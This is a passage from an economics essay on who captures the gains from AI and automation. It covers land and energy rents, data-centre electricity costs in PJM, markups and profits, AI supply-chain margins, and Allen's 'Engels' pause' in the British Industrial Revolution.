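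Contests such as lawsuits, wars and advertising campaigns also compete for spending, because each side wants more than its opponent has and so never has enough. If both sides in a lawsuit double their use of AI lawyers, neither is closer to winning, but each still has reason to match the other. Trammell shows that in the natural central case, the price of the contest's inputs halves each time their quantity doubles, so spending on the contest stays a constant share of income. That would stop labour's share from rising to one. If the side with the largest force always wins, the share spent on the contest can rise indefinitely.

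Some people may also want machine-made goods without limit. A billionaire who wants to explore space, live longer or create as many happy artificial minds as possible can always use more capital. Such people save more, so in the long run they own most of the wealth, and their spending determines who earns what. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg could turn Meta's profits into dividends and spend them on services provided by people, but prefers that the company build data centres. Imas replies that if most people had enough of what capital produces, returns on capital would fall and the rich would have less reason to keep investing.

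Time is limited as well. Trammell illustrates this with a second formula:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human services and N is the quality of machine-made experiences. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1, the best choice of L is zero, even if human services are free. For example, wealthy passengers who prefer driverless taxis would not switch to one with a driver even if the ride were free.

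The reason that seems hardest to answer is that inventors keep creating new things to buy, and advanced AI would speed up invention. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later people spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and phones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, as other companies invented alternatives.

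Hubmer's 2023 study of the United States found that richer households buy more labour-intensive goods and that machines had become cheaper relative to consumer goods, both of which could support labour's share. The share fell anyway, because technology made capital more useful. Imas concludes that growth still shifts spending towards people's work, while Trammell concludes that invention can outweigh this shift. Trammell's reading looks stronger on the narrow question of labour's share in the very long run. The Mongolian example is less decisive than it sounds, though, because making cars and phones also required workers, so labour as a whole never had to rely solely on the appeal of human work.

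### What evidence would favour each side

The most useful data would come from customers. Imas proposes asking people how much more they would pay for a service in which a person does one part than for the same service done entirely by machine. A large premium for everyday nursing or tutoring would support Imas's view, particularly if it grew with income and lasted after people got used to AI. A premium that was limited to art and live performance, or that shrank as people got used to AI, would support Trammell's.

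Comparing rich and poor households today is a weaker test, because both choose from the same products. A comment on Imas's essay notes that the spending of someone in medieval England with forty times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money in 2026. A more informative test would track the share of all spending that goes to human-intrinsic goods over decades, as incomes rise and new products appear.

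The market for compute is a test of how quickly people find new uses for machines. Jones and Tonetti found that computing's share of American business income has fallen since the dot-com boom, which suggests that extra computing power quickly loses value. But Patel observed in 2026 that an Nvidia H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were better and far more plentiful. If compute's share of income kept rising for years after chip supply had caught up with demand, that would support Trammell's view. If the share started falling again as compute became abundant, it would be more plausible that people soon have enough of what machines produce.

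Capital's share of the value created along an industry's whole supply chain would show whether machines were coming to do all the work. Trammell notes that this share is only about half for American computers and electronics, and that it has been very stable. If it approached 100 per cent in any industry, machines would have taken over that whole chain. Even then, labour's share of the whole economy could rise or fall, depending on how quickly people had enough of what the industry made.

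## Land, energy and other resources that cannot be multiplied

A data centre needs land, a great deal of electricity, and chips made from mined materials. Most models of full automation leave these needs out. In Restrepo's model, for example, compute grows without limit. But investment can produce more chips without producing more land, and if production needs a resource that investment cannot increase, the owners of that resource gain as everything else grows.

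### Ricardo's theory of rent

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo defined rent as the payment for "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". Any part of a farmer's payment that covers barns the landlord has built is a return on capital, because other people can build barns too.

Suppose a village has fields of three qualities. With the same labour and tools, a good field yields 100 sacks of wheat, a middling one 80 and a poor one 60. While good fields lie empty, nobody pays to use one. Once they are full, farmers start on the middling fields. A farmer would then do equally well paying 20 sacks for a good field or working a middling one rent-free, so good fields earn a rent of 20 sacks. When the village needs the poor fields as well, the rent rises to 40 sacks on the good fields and 20 on the middling ones. Workers and the owners of tools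 now share 60 sacks per field instead of 100, though the landlords have done nothing to earn the rent.

Ricardo concluded that rent is a result of expensive wheat, not its cause. As the population grows, income shifts to the owners of the better land.

### A pool of workers and machines on fixed land

Now let machines swell the workforce. Output Y depends on land, T, and on a pool of labour, N, in which people and machines do the same work. Land's exponent is 0.1, and A is the level of technology:

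Y = A × N^0.9 × T^0.1

Each member of the pool, human or machine, earns what one more of them would add:

wage = 0.9 × A × (T/N)^0.1

If machines multiply the pool by a thousand while land and technology stay the same, the wage falls by a factor of 1,000^0.1, or almost exactly 2, and technology has to double to restore it. If the pool grew by 18 per cent a year, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations, technology would have to improve by about 1.7 per cent a year to keep wages level. That is faster than total factor productivity has usually grown in the United States, but it may be modest for an economy in which machines also do the research.

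Output meanwhile rises about 500-fold, and so does the rent on each plot. Suppose there is one plot per person and output per person starts at $100,000 a year, split into a $90,000 wage and $10,000 in rent. The wage then falls to $45,000 and the rent rises to $5 million. A worker who owns a plot ends up with about fifty times their earlier income, while a worker who owns nothing ends up with half. The remaining $45 million or so of output per person goes to the owners of the machines.

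In this formula, better technology raises wages and rents in the same proportion, so it does not restore a worker's ability to rent land. A year's pay used to rent nine plots and now rents less than a hundredth of one, even after technology doubles.

Land's share of income stays at 10 per cent however large the pool becomes, because the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between land and the pool. Other elasticities give very different results, even when land starts with the same 10 per cent:

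| After the pool grows a thousandfold | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 9.9 times | 501 times | 816 times |
| Wage | 0.0001 times | 0.50 times | 0.90 times |
| Rent per plot | 98 times | 501 times | 29 times |
| Land's share of income (from 10%) | 99% | 10% | 0.4% |

If land and the pool are gross complements, as in the left-hand column, output can never pass ten times its starting level, and land's share rises towards 100 per cent. Technology that made everything more productive would have to improve about 10,000-fold to return the wage to its starting level, but technology that saves land would do so in all three columns if each plot could support only as much production as a thousand did before.

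Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor to their model in the same way and call it M, for minerals or matter. This overturns one of their more hopeful results, that wages grow by 2 per cent a year for ever if the tasks left to people shrink by 1 per cent a year. With M, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so people eventually stop saving and the capital stock stops growing. Automation continues, and workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks until they earn only what a unit of capital must earn to cover its depreciation and savers' impatience. With the paper's main parameters, that is 0.14 units of output a year, compared with 0.5 under full automation without M.

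Korinek and Suh also simulate this case with M's exponent at 0.1. Wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Those dates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. If the tasks left to people shrink by 1 per cent a year, people still do about 30 per cent of tasks after 25 years, and by the paper's condition labour would still be scarce then unless capital per worker had halved. With one unit of M and the main parameters unchanged, the equations imply that labour stays scarce for about a thousand years, until capital has grown more than 20,000-fold. The direction of the result follows from the assumptions, but the timing depends heavily on the parameters.

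In these models, some of what workers lose goes to landowners. Adding one more machine to the pool of workers and machines raises output by exactly what that machine earns, so landowners gain every dollar that the existing pool loses through the lower wage. A land tax could in principle reverse this transfer, since taxing land does not reduce the amount of land.

Workers can also lose as consumers, because a richer economy would bid up the price of well-located housing even if machines and factories could be multiplied freely and wages still bought as many manufactured goods. If rents double, a household that spends 30 per cent of its pay on rent needs 30 per cent more pay to live as before.

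### Could wages fall below the cost of food?

The research group Epoch AI has published the starkest version of this argument, in an essay that estimates the chance of human wages falling below subsistence (what a person needs to stay alive) at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Before the Industrial Revolution, farmland was scarce, technology improved slowly, and population growth kept most people close to subsistence. When wages fell below that level, people starved and the workforce shrank until wages recovered.

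Machines that can do all human work would remove this floor under wages. Their owners would keep adding them as long as each one earns more than its upkeep, which in the long run is mostly energy. Competition can therefore push the wage down to the cost of a machine's upkeep. If that is less than the cost of feeding a person who does the same work, the person's wage no longer buys enough food. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, since it guarantees only that the wage is above zero.

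People and machines would also compete for the same land. A very good hectare of wheat produces food energy at an average rate of about 3.5 kilowatts, enough to feed around 35 people on bread alone. A hectare of solar panels produces 50 kilowatts or more. So even if a machine needed as much power as a human body, about 100 watts, its owner could outbid the person for the land. Epoch AI describes a future in which so many machines compete for land that food becomes too expensive for anyone living on a wage.

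A short-run version of the argument replaces land with ordinary capital. Copies of an AI system could multiply as fast as chip factories can make hardware, while doubling the American railway network would take decades of planning and permits. Workers would then be plentiful relative to railways and factories until construction caught up.

In its essay, Epoch AI accepts that technical progress could outweigh scarcity for many years, even after machines can do all human work, but argues that progress must eventually end. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to doubt 30,000 more years of steady growth, but it is little help in predicting the next hundred years.

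Resources also take only a small part of income today. If the exponent on the fixed factor were 0.012, mining's share of US GDP, instead of 0.1, a thousandfold larger pool would lower the wage by only 8 per cent. But mining, which includes oil and gas, is an imperfect measure because it includes miners' wages and the return on drilling rigs and leaves out the land under farms and cities.

A small share can also grow quickly. Mining fell from 2.9 per cent of GDP in 2008 to 0.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, according to FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026). Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, its value added rose by 36 per cent, from an annual rate of $379 billion to $518 billion, or about 1.6 per cent of GDP, according to ALFRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026). Mines and wells cannot expand that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.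 Buyers who cannot easily use less of something spend more on it when its price rises, which is how gross complements behave. At least in the short run, the left-hand column of the table seems a better guide to oil and gas than the right-hand one.

Over longer periods, people have been good at finding substitutes. In his Forethought essay, Trammell notes that economies moved from animal power to coal, oil, natural gas and solar power, and that farmers learned to grow food on ever less land. As land's share of income rises, inventors also have more to gain from finding ways to use less land. But new technology can also create new uses for a resource. Oil was once only a lamp fuel. After engineers found ways to burn it in cars and jets and turn it into plastic, its share of GDP rose even though production had grown a thousandfold. And switching from one energy source to another does not remove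 the need for energy.

New supply could postpone the problem for a long time, but for much less time if growth is explosive. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 terawatts. If energy use rose by 18 per cent a year, in step with output in Korinek and Suh's simulations, it would take about 55 years to equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth. At 2 per cent a year, it would take more than four centuries.

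Much therefore depends on how fast the machine economy grows and how much energy it needs per unit of output. Epoch AI's odds for the next century make sense if growth is explosive and resource-saving technology improves slowly, but they look too high if either assumption is wrong. Its essay presents the odds as guesses and does not derive them from a model.

Epoch AI also stresses that its argument concerns wages, not welfare. People could live well on dividends, government payments or charity even if their wages could not feed them. In the example with one plot per person, the worker whose wage halved became very rich if they owned a plot. Resources would be ample in total, but a person's welfare would depend on whether they owned enough, or received enough from others, to buy food and housing.

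### Lasting rents and temporary shortages

AI companies were already competing for scarce inputs in 2025 and 2026, but most of these were only temporarily scarce, meaning that a higher price would increase their supply within a few years.

More chips can be made, although Korinek and Suh warn that supply may take a long time to catch up with demand. Until it does, Patel notes, smarter models can keep chip rental prices high because they make each hour of computing worth more.

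Grid connections and power stations can also be built, but more slowly, because they need permits, transmission lines and heavy equipment. The value of a data centre site comes partly from things that can be built and partly from the land itself. A field beside a substation can be worth far more than a similar field ten miles away. Most of that premium is for the connection and shrinks if the grid company builds another substation nearby. The rest, perhaps for being close to a city or a river, is rent in Ricardo's sense.

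In practice, the line between true rents and quasi-rents is less sharp. A shortage that lasts fifteen years is effectively permanent for a household that has to pay the higher prices, and a local ban on new power lines can turn a quasi-rent into something close to a true rent.

### Who gains and who pays for electricity

The clearest evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest electricity market in the United States. It serves about 66 million people in a region that includes northern Virginia, where data centres are especially concentrated. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available when demand is highest. Within each area of the region, every accepted station receives the same price, which depends on the most expensive offer needed to meet forecast demand.

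This works like the village's fields. Suppose PJM needs 100 power stations, and the most expensive costs $10 million a year to keep available. PJM pays each of them $10 million, or $1 billion in total. A group of data centres then raises demand enough to require one more station, and the cheapest one left costs $20 million a year. PJM now pays 101 stations $20 million each, or $2.02 billion. Of the extra $1.02 billion, only $20 million goes to the additional station. The other $1 billion goes to the owners of stations that were running anyway. All of PJM's customers share the cost.

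PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the costs of the latest capacity auction to data centres, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The $6.3 billion would come to about $95 for each person in the region if customers bore all of it, though businesses pay part of it directly. The money goes to electricity generators (Industrial Info Resources, 2026, *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs*).

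These auctions are only one part of the cost of power. By late August, PJM's total wholesale costs for the year had risen by 46 per cent, or about $18 billion, to $56.7 billion, and the monitor attributed 9 per cent of the total, about $5 billion, to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Most of the rise therefore seems to have had other causes, unless the 9 per cent leaves out what data centres' demand added to the price that everyone else pays.

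Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, estimate that residents' power bills rose by about 20 per cent and attribute the rise mainly to the design of PJM's auctions and to its forecasts of supply and demand. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the power supply of data centres, so its customers have a stake in the question. After rebuilding PJM's main planning model, they estimated that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

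The two accounts are partly compatible, because data centres can create a shortage while the auction's rules determine how much existing power stations earn from it. Even if Boswall and colleagues are right about the $12 billion, that is less than a fifth of the charges from the four auctions, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same years.

For a household that used to pay $150 a month for electricity, a 20 per cent increase costs $360 a year. That is 0.9 per cent of a $40,000 salary, slightly more than the 0.7 per cent that AI adds to the average wage by 2030 in the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario. The comparison is rough, and data centres caused only part of the increase. But a fairly small rise in resource costs can cancel a fairly small wage gain, particularly for people on low pay, who spend a larger share of their income on electricity.

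So far, high prices have attracted little new supply to PJM. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that prices in the July 2026 auction hit the legal cap while the reserve shortfall grew. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told him that the system was neither attracting new capacity nor persuading customers to use less at busy times. The cap limits what existing power stations can earn from the shortage, but it also limits the return on building new ones.

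PJM has responded with a plan for a separate auction to buy the missing capacity. It expects data centres' demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038, roughly the output of 70 large nuclear reactors (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM acknowledged that the plan would succeed only if state governments protected ordinary customers from costs being shifted onto them. Its board also proposed rules for cutting power to data centres (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). Cutting their supply when demand is high would reduce the number of power stations the region needs.

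Consumer advocates also object to the forecasts. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November 2026 they and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. If some of the expected data centres are never built, households will have paid higher prices for unneeded capacity.

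## Profits, innovators and customers

A shortage of power lets the owners of existing power stations charge more than their costs. A firm can also charge more than its costs if rivals cannot copy its product, perhaps because it holds a patent, or if its customers find it hard to switch. Most of the models so far leave this out because they assume competition pushes prices down to cost.

### How a markup lowers the labour share

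A firm's markup is its price divided by its marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. Suppose a bakery pays its workers $20 an hour and one more hour of work produces ten more loaves. Leaving flour aside, a loaf then costs $2. If competition holds the price at $2, the extra loaves sell for $20 and the worker receives all of it. If the bakery can charge $2.50, a markup of 1.25, the loaves sell for $25 and the worker still receives $20.

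The same reasoning applied to the whole workforce gives a formula that Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, use:

labour share = labour's output elasticity / markup

Labour's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1 per cent more labour. At an elasticity of 0.66, the labour share is 60 per cent if the markup is 1.1 and 53 per cent if it is 1.25. With constant returns to scale and no fixed costs, the rest of income divides as follows:

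| Markup | Labour | Normal return to capital | Pure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| 1.25 | 53% | 27% | 20% |

A higher markup reduces labour's and capital's shares of income in the same proportion. Someone who leases a van to a firm with market power gains nothing from that power. ProMarket (2016), a University of Chicago publication, explains that if markups stay fixed, any change in technology that lowers labour's share must raise capital's share by the same amount. If both shares fall together, markups have probably risen.

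A higher markup also lowers the real wage. If technology and capital do not change, raising the markup from 1.1 to 1.25 cuts the wage by 12 per cent. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, AI raises the average wage by 2.1 per cent by 2030. A rise in the markup from 1.10 to about 1.12 would cancel that gain.

The formula uses a markup on value added, while many published markups are ratios of price to all costs, including materials. For a firm that spends half its revenue on materials, a markup of 1.25 on value added is only 1.11 on sales. A high markup also doesn't necessarily mean high pure profit. A drug company that spent $1 billion developing a medicine has to charge far more than the cost of making each pill just to break even.

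### How much innovators keep

Suppose an optician invents a way to make glasses for $30 a pair when rivals make and sell them for $50. The optician patents it and charges $45. Customers gain $5 on each pair and the optician gains $15, some of which may go to staff. When the patent expires, rivals copy the method, the price falls to $30, and customers get the whole $20 from then on.

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the gains from innovation went to innovators in the postwar American economy. He defines Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, as those that firms earn by keeping some of the returns from their own innovations. Nordhaus worked out how profits should behave if innovators kept a fraction of each productivity gain and gradually lost it to competitors, then estimated that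 fraction from data on US business outside farming.

In a 2004 version of the study, covering 1948 to 2001, innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the gain. That slice shrank by roughly 20 per cent a year, and over the whole life of an innovation they kept 2.2 per cent. If the gain to society lasts for ever and d is the rate at which people discount future benefits, net of growth, the arithmetic is

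share kept = 0.07 × d / (d + 0.20)

A discount rate d of about 9 per cent reproduces the innovators' 2.2 per cent share. At 4 per cent their share would be 1.2 per cent, because a lower rate gives more weight to customers' gains, which come later. The 2005 revision adds estimates for major industries and again finds that innovators kept a minuscule fraction of the gains.

The estimate is an average over many improvements, so it is a poor guide to the rare invention that makes its owner very rich. It ends in 2001, before most of today's large software platforms existed. It counts only profits, so it leaves out inventors' salaries and bonuses. Because Nordhaus infers the fraction from how profits and productivity moved together, anything else that affected both would distort it. Even if the true share were five times as large, customers would still have received nearly nine tenths of the value.

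### What the innovator's employees receive

The staff's share is easier to measure for individual firms. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019) linked American patent applications from roughly 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of firms and workers. Among first-time applicants in the same technological area and year, they compared firms whose application the patent office initially allowed with firms whose application it initially rejected. The two groups had looked alike before the decision, so later differences probably came from the patent.

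Most patents are worth little, and the less valuable ones had no detectable effect on pay or profits. For the most valuable fifth, the firm's surplus (pay plus earnings before interest, tax and depreciation) rose by about $12,400 per worker per year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, or 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. At that rate, $4.50 of the optician's $15 on each pair would go to staff and $10.50 to the owners.

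Employees who had been at the firm since the year of the application gained much more, about $7,800 a year, or 61 cents per dollar of surplus. Leaving out anyone ever named as an inventor lowers this to 48 cents. The gains went mostly to men, to company officers and to the better-paid half of the staff. New recruits started on the same pay as before, and people who left gained little.

Kline and colleagues explain the pattern by the cost of replacing people. Losing an experienced employee costs one of these firms about a year of a new recruit's pay, so after a valuable patent the firm pays more to keep the people it would struggle to replace. The groups whose pay rose most also became least likely to leave, which is consistent with this explanation.

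Where AI makes experienced staff easier to replace, firms have less reason to share profits with them. But at the firms that develop AI, a few researchers are very hard to replace, and whatever these firms pay to keep them counts as labour income in the national accounts. The evidence comes from small firms, with a median of 17 workers, so the 30-cent figure may not apply to a company with tens of thousands.

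### Superstar firms

Labour's share can fall even if no firm changes how it divides its income. Suppose an industry has one very productive firm that pays 40 per cent of its value added to labour, while the others pay 65 per cent. If the productive firm makes a fifth of the industry's value added, labour's overall share is 60 per cent. If that fifth grows to half, labour's share falls to 52.5 per cent.

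Autor and colleagues call such companies superstar firms. They are larger because their production costs are lower, and in most models larger firms charge higher markups, which gives them lower labour shares. Anything that moves customers towards the most productive firms, such as websites that make prices easy to compare, therefore lowers the whole industry's labour share.

They tested this on US census data. In manufacturing, the share of value added going to pay and benefits fell by 18.5 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, but by only 0.2 points in the average surviving firm. Nearly all of the fall came from surviving firms with low labour shares growing faster than the others. When they counted pay without benefits, the share fell by 16.1 points overall and by 2.9 points in the average surviving firm. In all six sectors they studied, including retail and finance, labour's share tended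 to fall further in industries where sales became more concentrated in a few firms.

This is strong evidence against any explanation in which every firm replaces workers with machines at a similar pace, but weaker evidence about why the large firms grew. They may have won customers with lower prices and better products, or regulators may have let them buy up and squeeze out competitors. Autor and colleagues favour the first explanation because productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated, and because similar trends appeared in Europe, where competition authorities have been stricter. The difference matters a good deal to customers, who pay less than before under the first explanation and more under the second.

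### Did pure profits rise?

American corporate profits rose from 7.2 per cent of gross domestic income in 1980 to 11.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). These figures include the normal return on capital as well as pure profit.

To separate pure profit from the cost of capital, Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, estimates what firms would have paid to rent all the capital they own. For example, a firm might have $500,000 of value added and a wage bill of $360,000. Its offices are worth $880,000 and need to return 5 per cent a year, while its laptops are worth $70,000 and need to return 41 per cent because they lose value so quickly. Capital therefore costs $72,700 a year. After wages and capital costs, the firm has $67,300 left as pure profit, or 13 per cent of value added.

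By this method, labour's share of value added in American non-financial corporations fell by 11 per cent between 1984 and 2014. Capital's share fell by 22 per cent, from 32 to 25 per cent of value added, while pure profit rose from −5.6 to 7.9 per cent. By 2014 the increase in profit was worth $1.2 trillion a year, or $14,600 per employee.

A higher markup alone would have cut both shares by the same proportion, so something else must also have lowered capital's share. The most likely cause is the fall in interest rates. The annual return that firms needed on their capital, including depreciation, fell from about 19 per cent in 1984 to about 13 per cent in 2014. Firms did not buy enough extra capital to offset this fall, as one would expect if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one.

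The calculation treats everything left over as profit, so any error in the cost of capital produces an equal error in measured profit. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *What to do with missing payments to factors of production*, call the remainder "factorless income" and doubt that most of it is profit. When they extend the series back, it is high in the 1960s and 1970s, collapses around 1980 and then slowly recovers, moving almost exactly opposite to the interest rate. Barkai and Benzell (2018), in *70 Years of US Corporate Profits*, agree that the profit share was higher just after the Second World War than it is now. A series that begins in 1984 therefore begins near the low point, and the negative profit for that year suggests that the method overstated the cost of capital then.

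Karabarbounis and Neiman offer two other explanations. Firms may own capital that statisticians do not count, such as trained staff and well-known brands. Or investors may have demanded a larger premium for the risk of owning businesses, so the true cost of capital fell much less than the yield on government bonds. They find the second explanation more promising but acknowledge that it needs direct evidence.

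Barkai tested whether missing capital or a higher risk premium could explain the rise in profits. Existing estimates of spending on brands, training and organisation explain only about one percentage point of the 13.5-point rise. Explaining even half of it would take at least $22 trillion of uncounted capital in 2014, over 50 per cent more than all the capital in official statistics. If the risk premium had risen by three percentage points, profits would still have risen by 10 points. Missing capital is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise. The role of risk is less settled, because a larger increase in the premium would explain more of it. Pure profits seem to have risen after the early 1980s as they recovered from a low, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

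### Who keeps AI's value in late 2026

AI reaches customers through a chain of firms. A chip designer sells processors to a cloud provider, which rents them to an AI developer, which sells access to a model. Each can charge above cost only if its buyers have few alternatives.

Chip designers have so far earned the most visible profits. NVIDIA, the largest, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. It sold its products for about four times their direct cost, a gross margin of 74.8 per cent. After research and other expenses, it kept two thirds of revenue as operating income.

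NVIDIA's margin was 1.4 points higher than a year before, although a brief shortage alone should have made it shrink as output grew. But demand grew too, so a temporary quasi-rent could look the same for some time. NVIDIA expects a margin of 71 to 72 per cent in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This small fall could come from the cost of launching a new product as easily as from competition.

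Cloud providers' profits from AI are harder to judge, partly because they depend on how long a chip stays useful. Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $15,000 a year after electricity and staff. If it lasts six years, it loses about $6,700 of value a year, leaving an annual profit of about $8,300. If it lasts three years, the annual profit is about $1,700. Rental prices for Nvidia's older H100 chips have risen, as Patel pointed out, which is evidence that chips last longer, but a glut of new chips could push prices back down.

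Anthropic has published more financial detail than any other AI developer, in the documents it filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in the spring of 2026, which brought its first operating profit. Press reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.

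Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which is about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a smaller figure of $441 billion. On either figure, Anthropic carries much of the risk, because it will still owe its suppliers the money if the price of AI falls faster than expected.

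The price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen very fast. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The price of a finished task fell less for many users, who moved to better models that use far more tokens. Open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, add to the downward pressure on prices. Companies that host the same open model compete mainly on price, which tends to push prices towards the cost of compute. A developer with a closed model can then charge extra only for what open models cannot yet do.

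By Nordhaus's arithmetic, at a discount rate of 9 per cent, a developer with a six-month lead would keep about 4 per cent of the total value of a new ability if it captured all the value during those six months and none afterwards.

That calculation assumes that rivals catch up. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up its own development, and the company expects to lose to competitors if this fails. If this approach worked much better for the leader than for everyone else, the leader would pull further ahead, and the postwar record would be a poor guide. But if followers could use similar tools or copy the leader's methods, prices would keep falling.

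### How much reaches users

People who use AI directly gain the difference between what it is worth to them and what they pay. In 2025, economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this gain by offering Americans money to give up generative AI for a month. The average user wanted $98, which comes to about $97 billion for 82 million users over the twelve months of 2024. Since many people use free versions, very little of this gain appears in GDP or in any measure of real wages.

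The figure is best read as an order of magnitude, because people may misjudge how much they would miss a tool, and some of its value to one user disappears when everyone has it. For example, a polished letter helps a job applicant mainly when other applicants' letters are worse.

Many of AI's customers are firms, and their savings reach households only if competition leads them to cut prices. Accountants usually face such competition, but the owner of a town's only pharmacy can automate the paperwork, leave prices unchanged and keep the savings as profit. Some of the gains from AI can therefore go to businesses outside the AI industry that may have only subscribed to a chatbot.

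Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, expects the gains from AI to go first to large firms. In Roytburg (2026), *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, he compares AI with the railways and the dot-com boom, when a few large companies gained most at first. In the 1990s, cheaper software later spread through the economy and wages rose. AI may not spread as quickly.

The lasting scarcity could therefore be at any of several points in the AI supply chain. Chip designers face competition from rivals and from large customers that design their own processors, but a new chip takes years to develop and its buyers have to adapt their software to it. AI developers' leads over their rivals look shorter, unless AI starts to speed up its own development. Electricity and land may stay scarce for longer than chips or leading AI models. Further down the chain, some firms have protection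 from competition that AI does not weaken, such as a licence or exclusive data.

Nobody has yet measured how a dollar spent on AI is divided among these firms, or how much of the savings from AI its business customers have passed on through lower prices. The second gap matters more for workers, because lower prices are the main way that people with no stake in the AI industry would gain from it. If chip margins fell as supply caught up, that would suggest a quasi-rent was ending, but households would benefit only if the prices of ordinary services that use AI, such as accounting and insurance, also fell.

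## Wages and profits in the British Industrial Revolution

During the British Industrial Revolution, machines made cotton cloth far cheaper, but workers spent most of their pay on food and rent. Output per worker rose for decades before wages caught up, and economic historians still disagree about how much of the gain went to the owners of the machines.

### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares wages with output per worker in Britain from 1760 to 1913. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English industrial workers in 1845.

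| Growth per year | Output per worker | Points due to more capital per worker | Points due to total factor productivity | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1.61% |

Land per worker fell throughout, which subtracted a little from growth.

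Wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, just as the famous inventions began to affect the whole economy. The factor-price equation implies that the gain went to the owners of capital or land. If land rents had not changed, Allen's weights imply that the return on capital grew by about 2 per cent a year, enough to double it in 35 years. Allen's profit rate did roughly double, from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. However, Allen calculates profits as whatever remains of GDP after wages and rents, so this rise is not independent confirmation.

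Allen explains both periods with a growth model in which capital and labour are strong complements (the elasticity of substitution is about 0.2). Much of the investment went into housing and infrastructure for growing towns, and each new worker needed a roughly fixed amount of both. Many trades also had little choice of equipment. In the 1760s, for example, weavers in high-wage England and low-wage India used similar looms.

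New technology in the model makes each worker more productive, which has the same effect as adding workers. When it sped up after 1800, capital became scarce, so its return and its share of income rose while the wage stood still. Those higher profits then paid for more capital. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all investment came from profits and rents:

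investment as a share of income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share

Investment is 6.7 per cent of income if profits and rents each take 20 per cent, and 9.5 per cent if profits take 40 per cent and rents 12. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the capital stock was growing fast enough to keep up with technology. The profit rate levelled off and wages began to rise with productivity.

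Allen also ran the model with one cause removed at a time. Without faster productivity growth, neither output per worker nor inequality rose. Without population growth, wages rose almost in step with output, because savers no longer had to equip so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth alone does not produce a pause in wage growth.

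The model reproduces the timing of the pause, but Allen set its parameters to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860, so only the years in between and afterwards test it. It also worked almost as well when he recalibrated it to the more optimistic wage estimates of the economic historian Gregory Clark, so its fit does little to show which estimates are right.

### What workers made and what they bought

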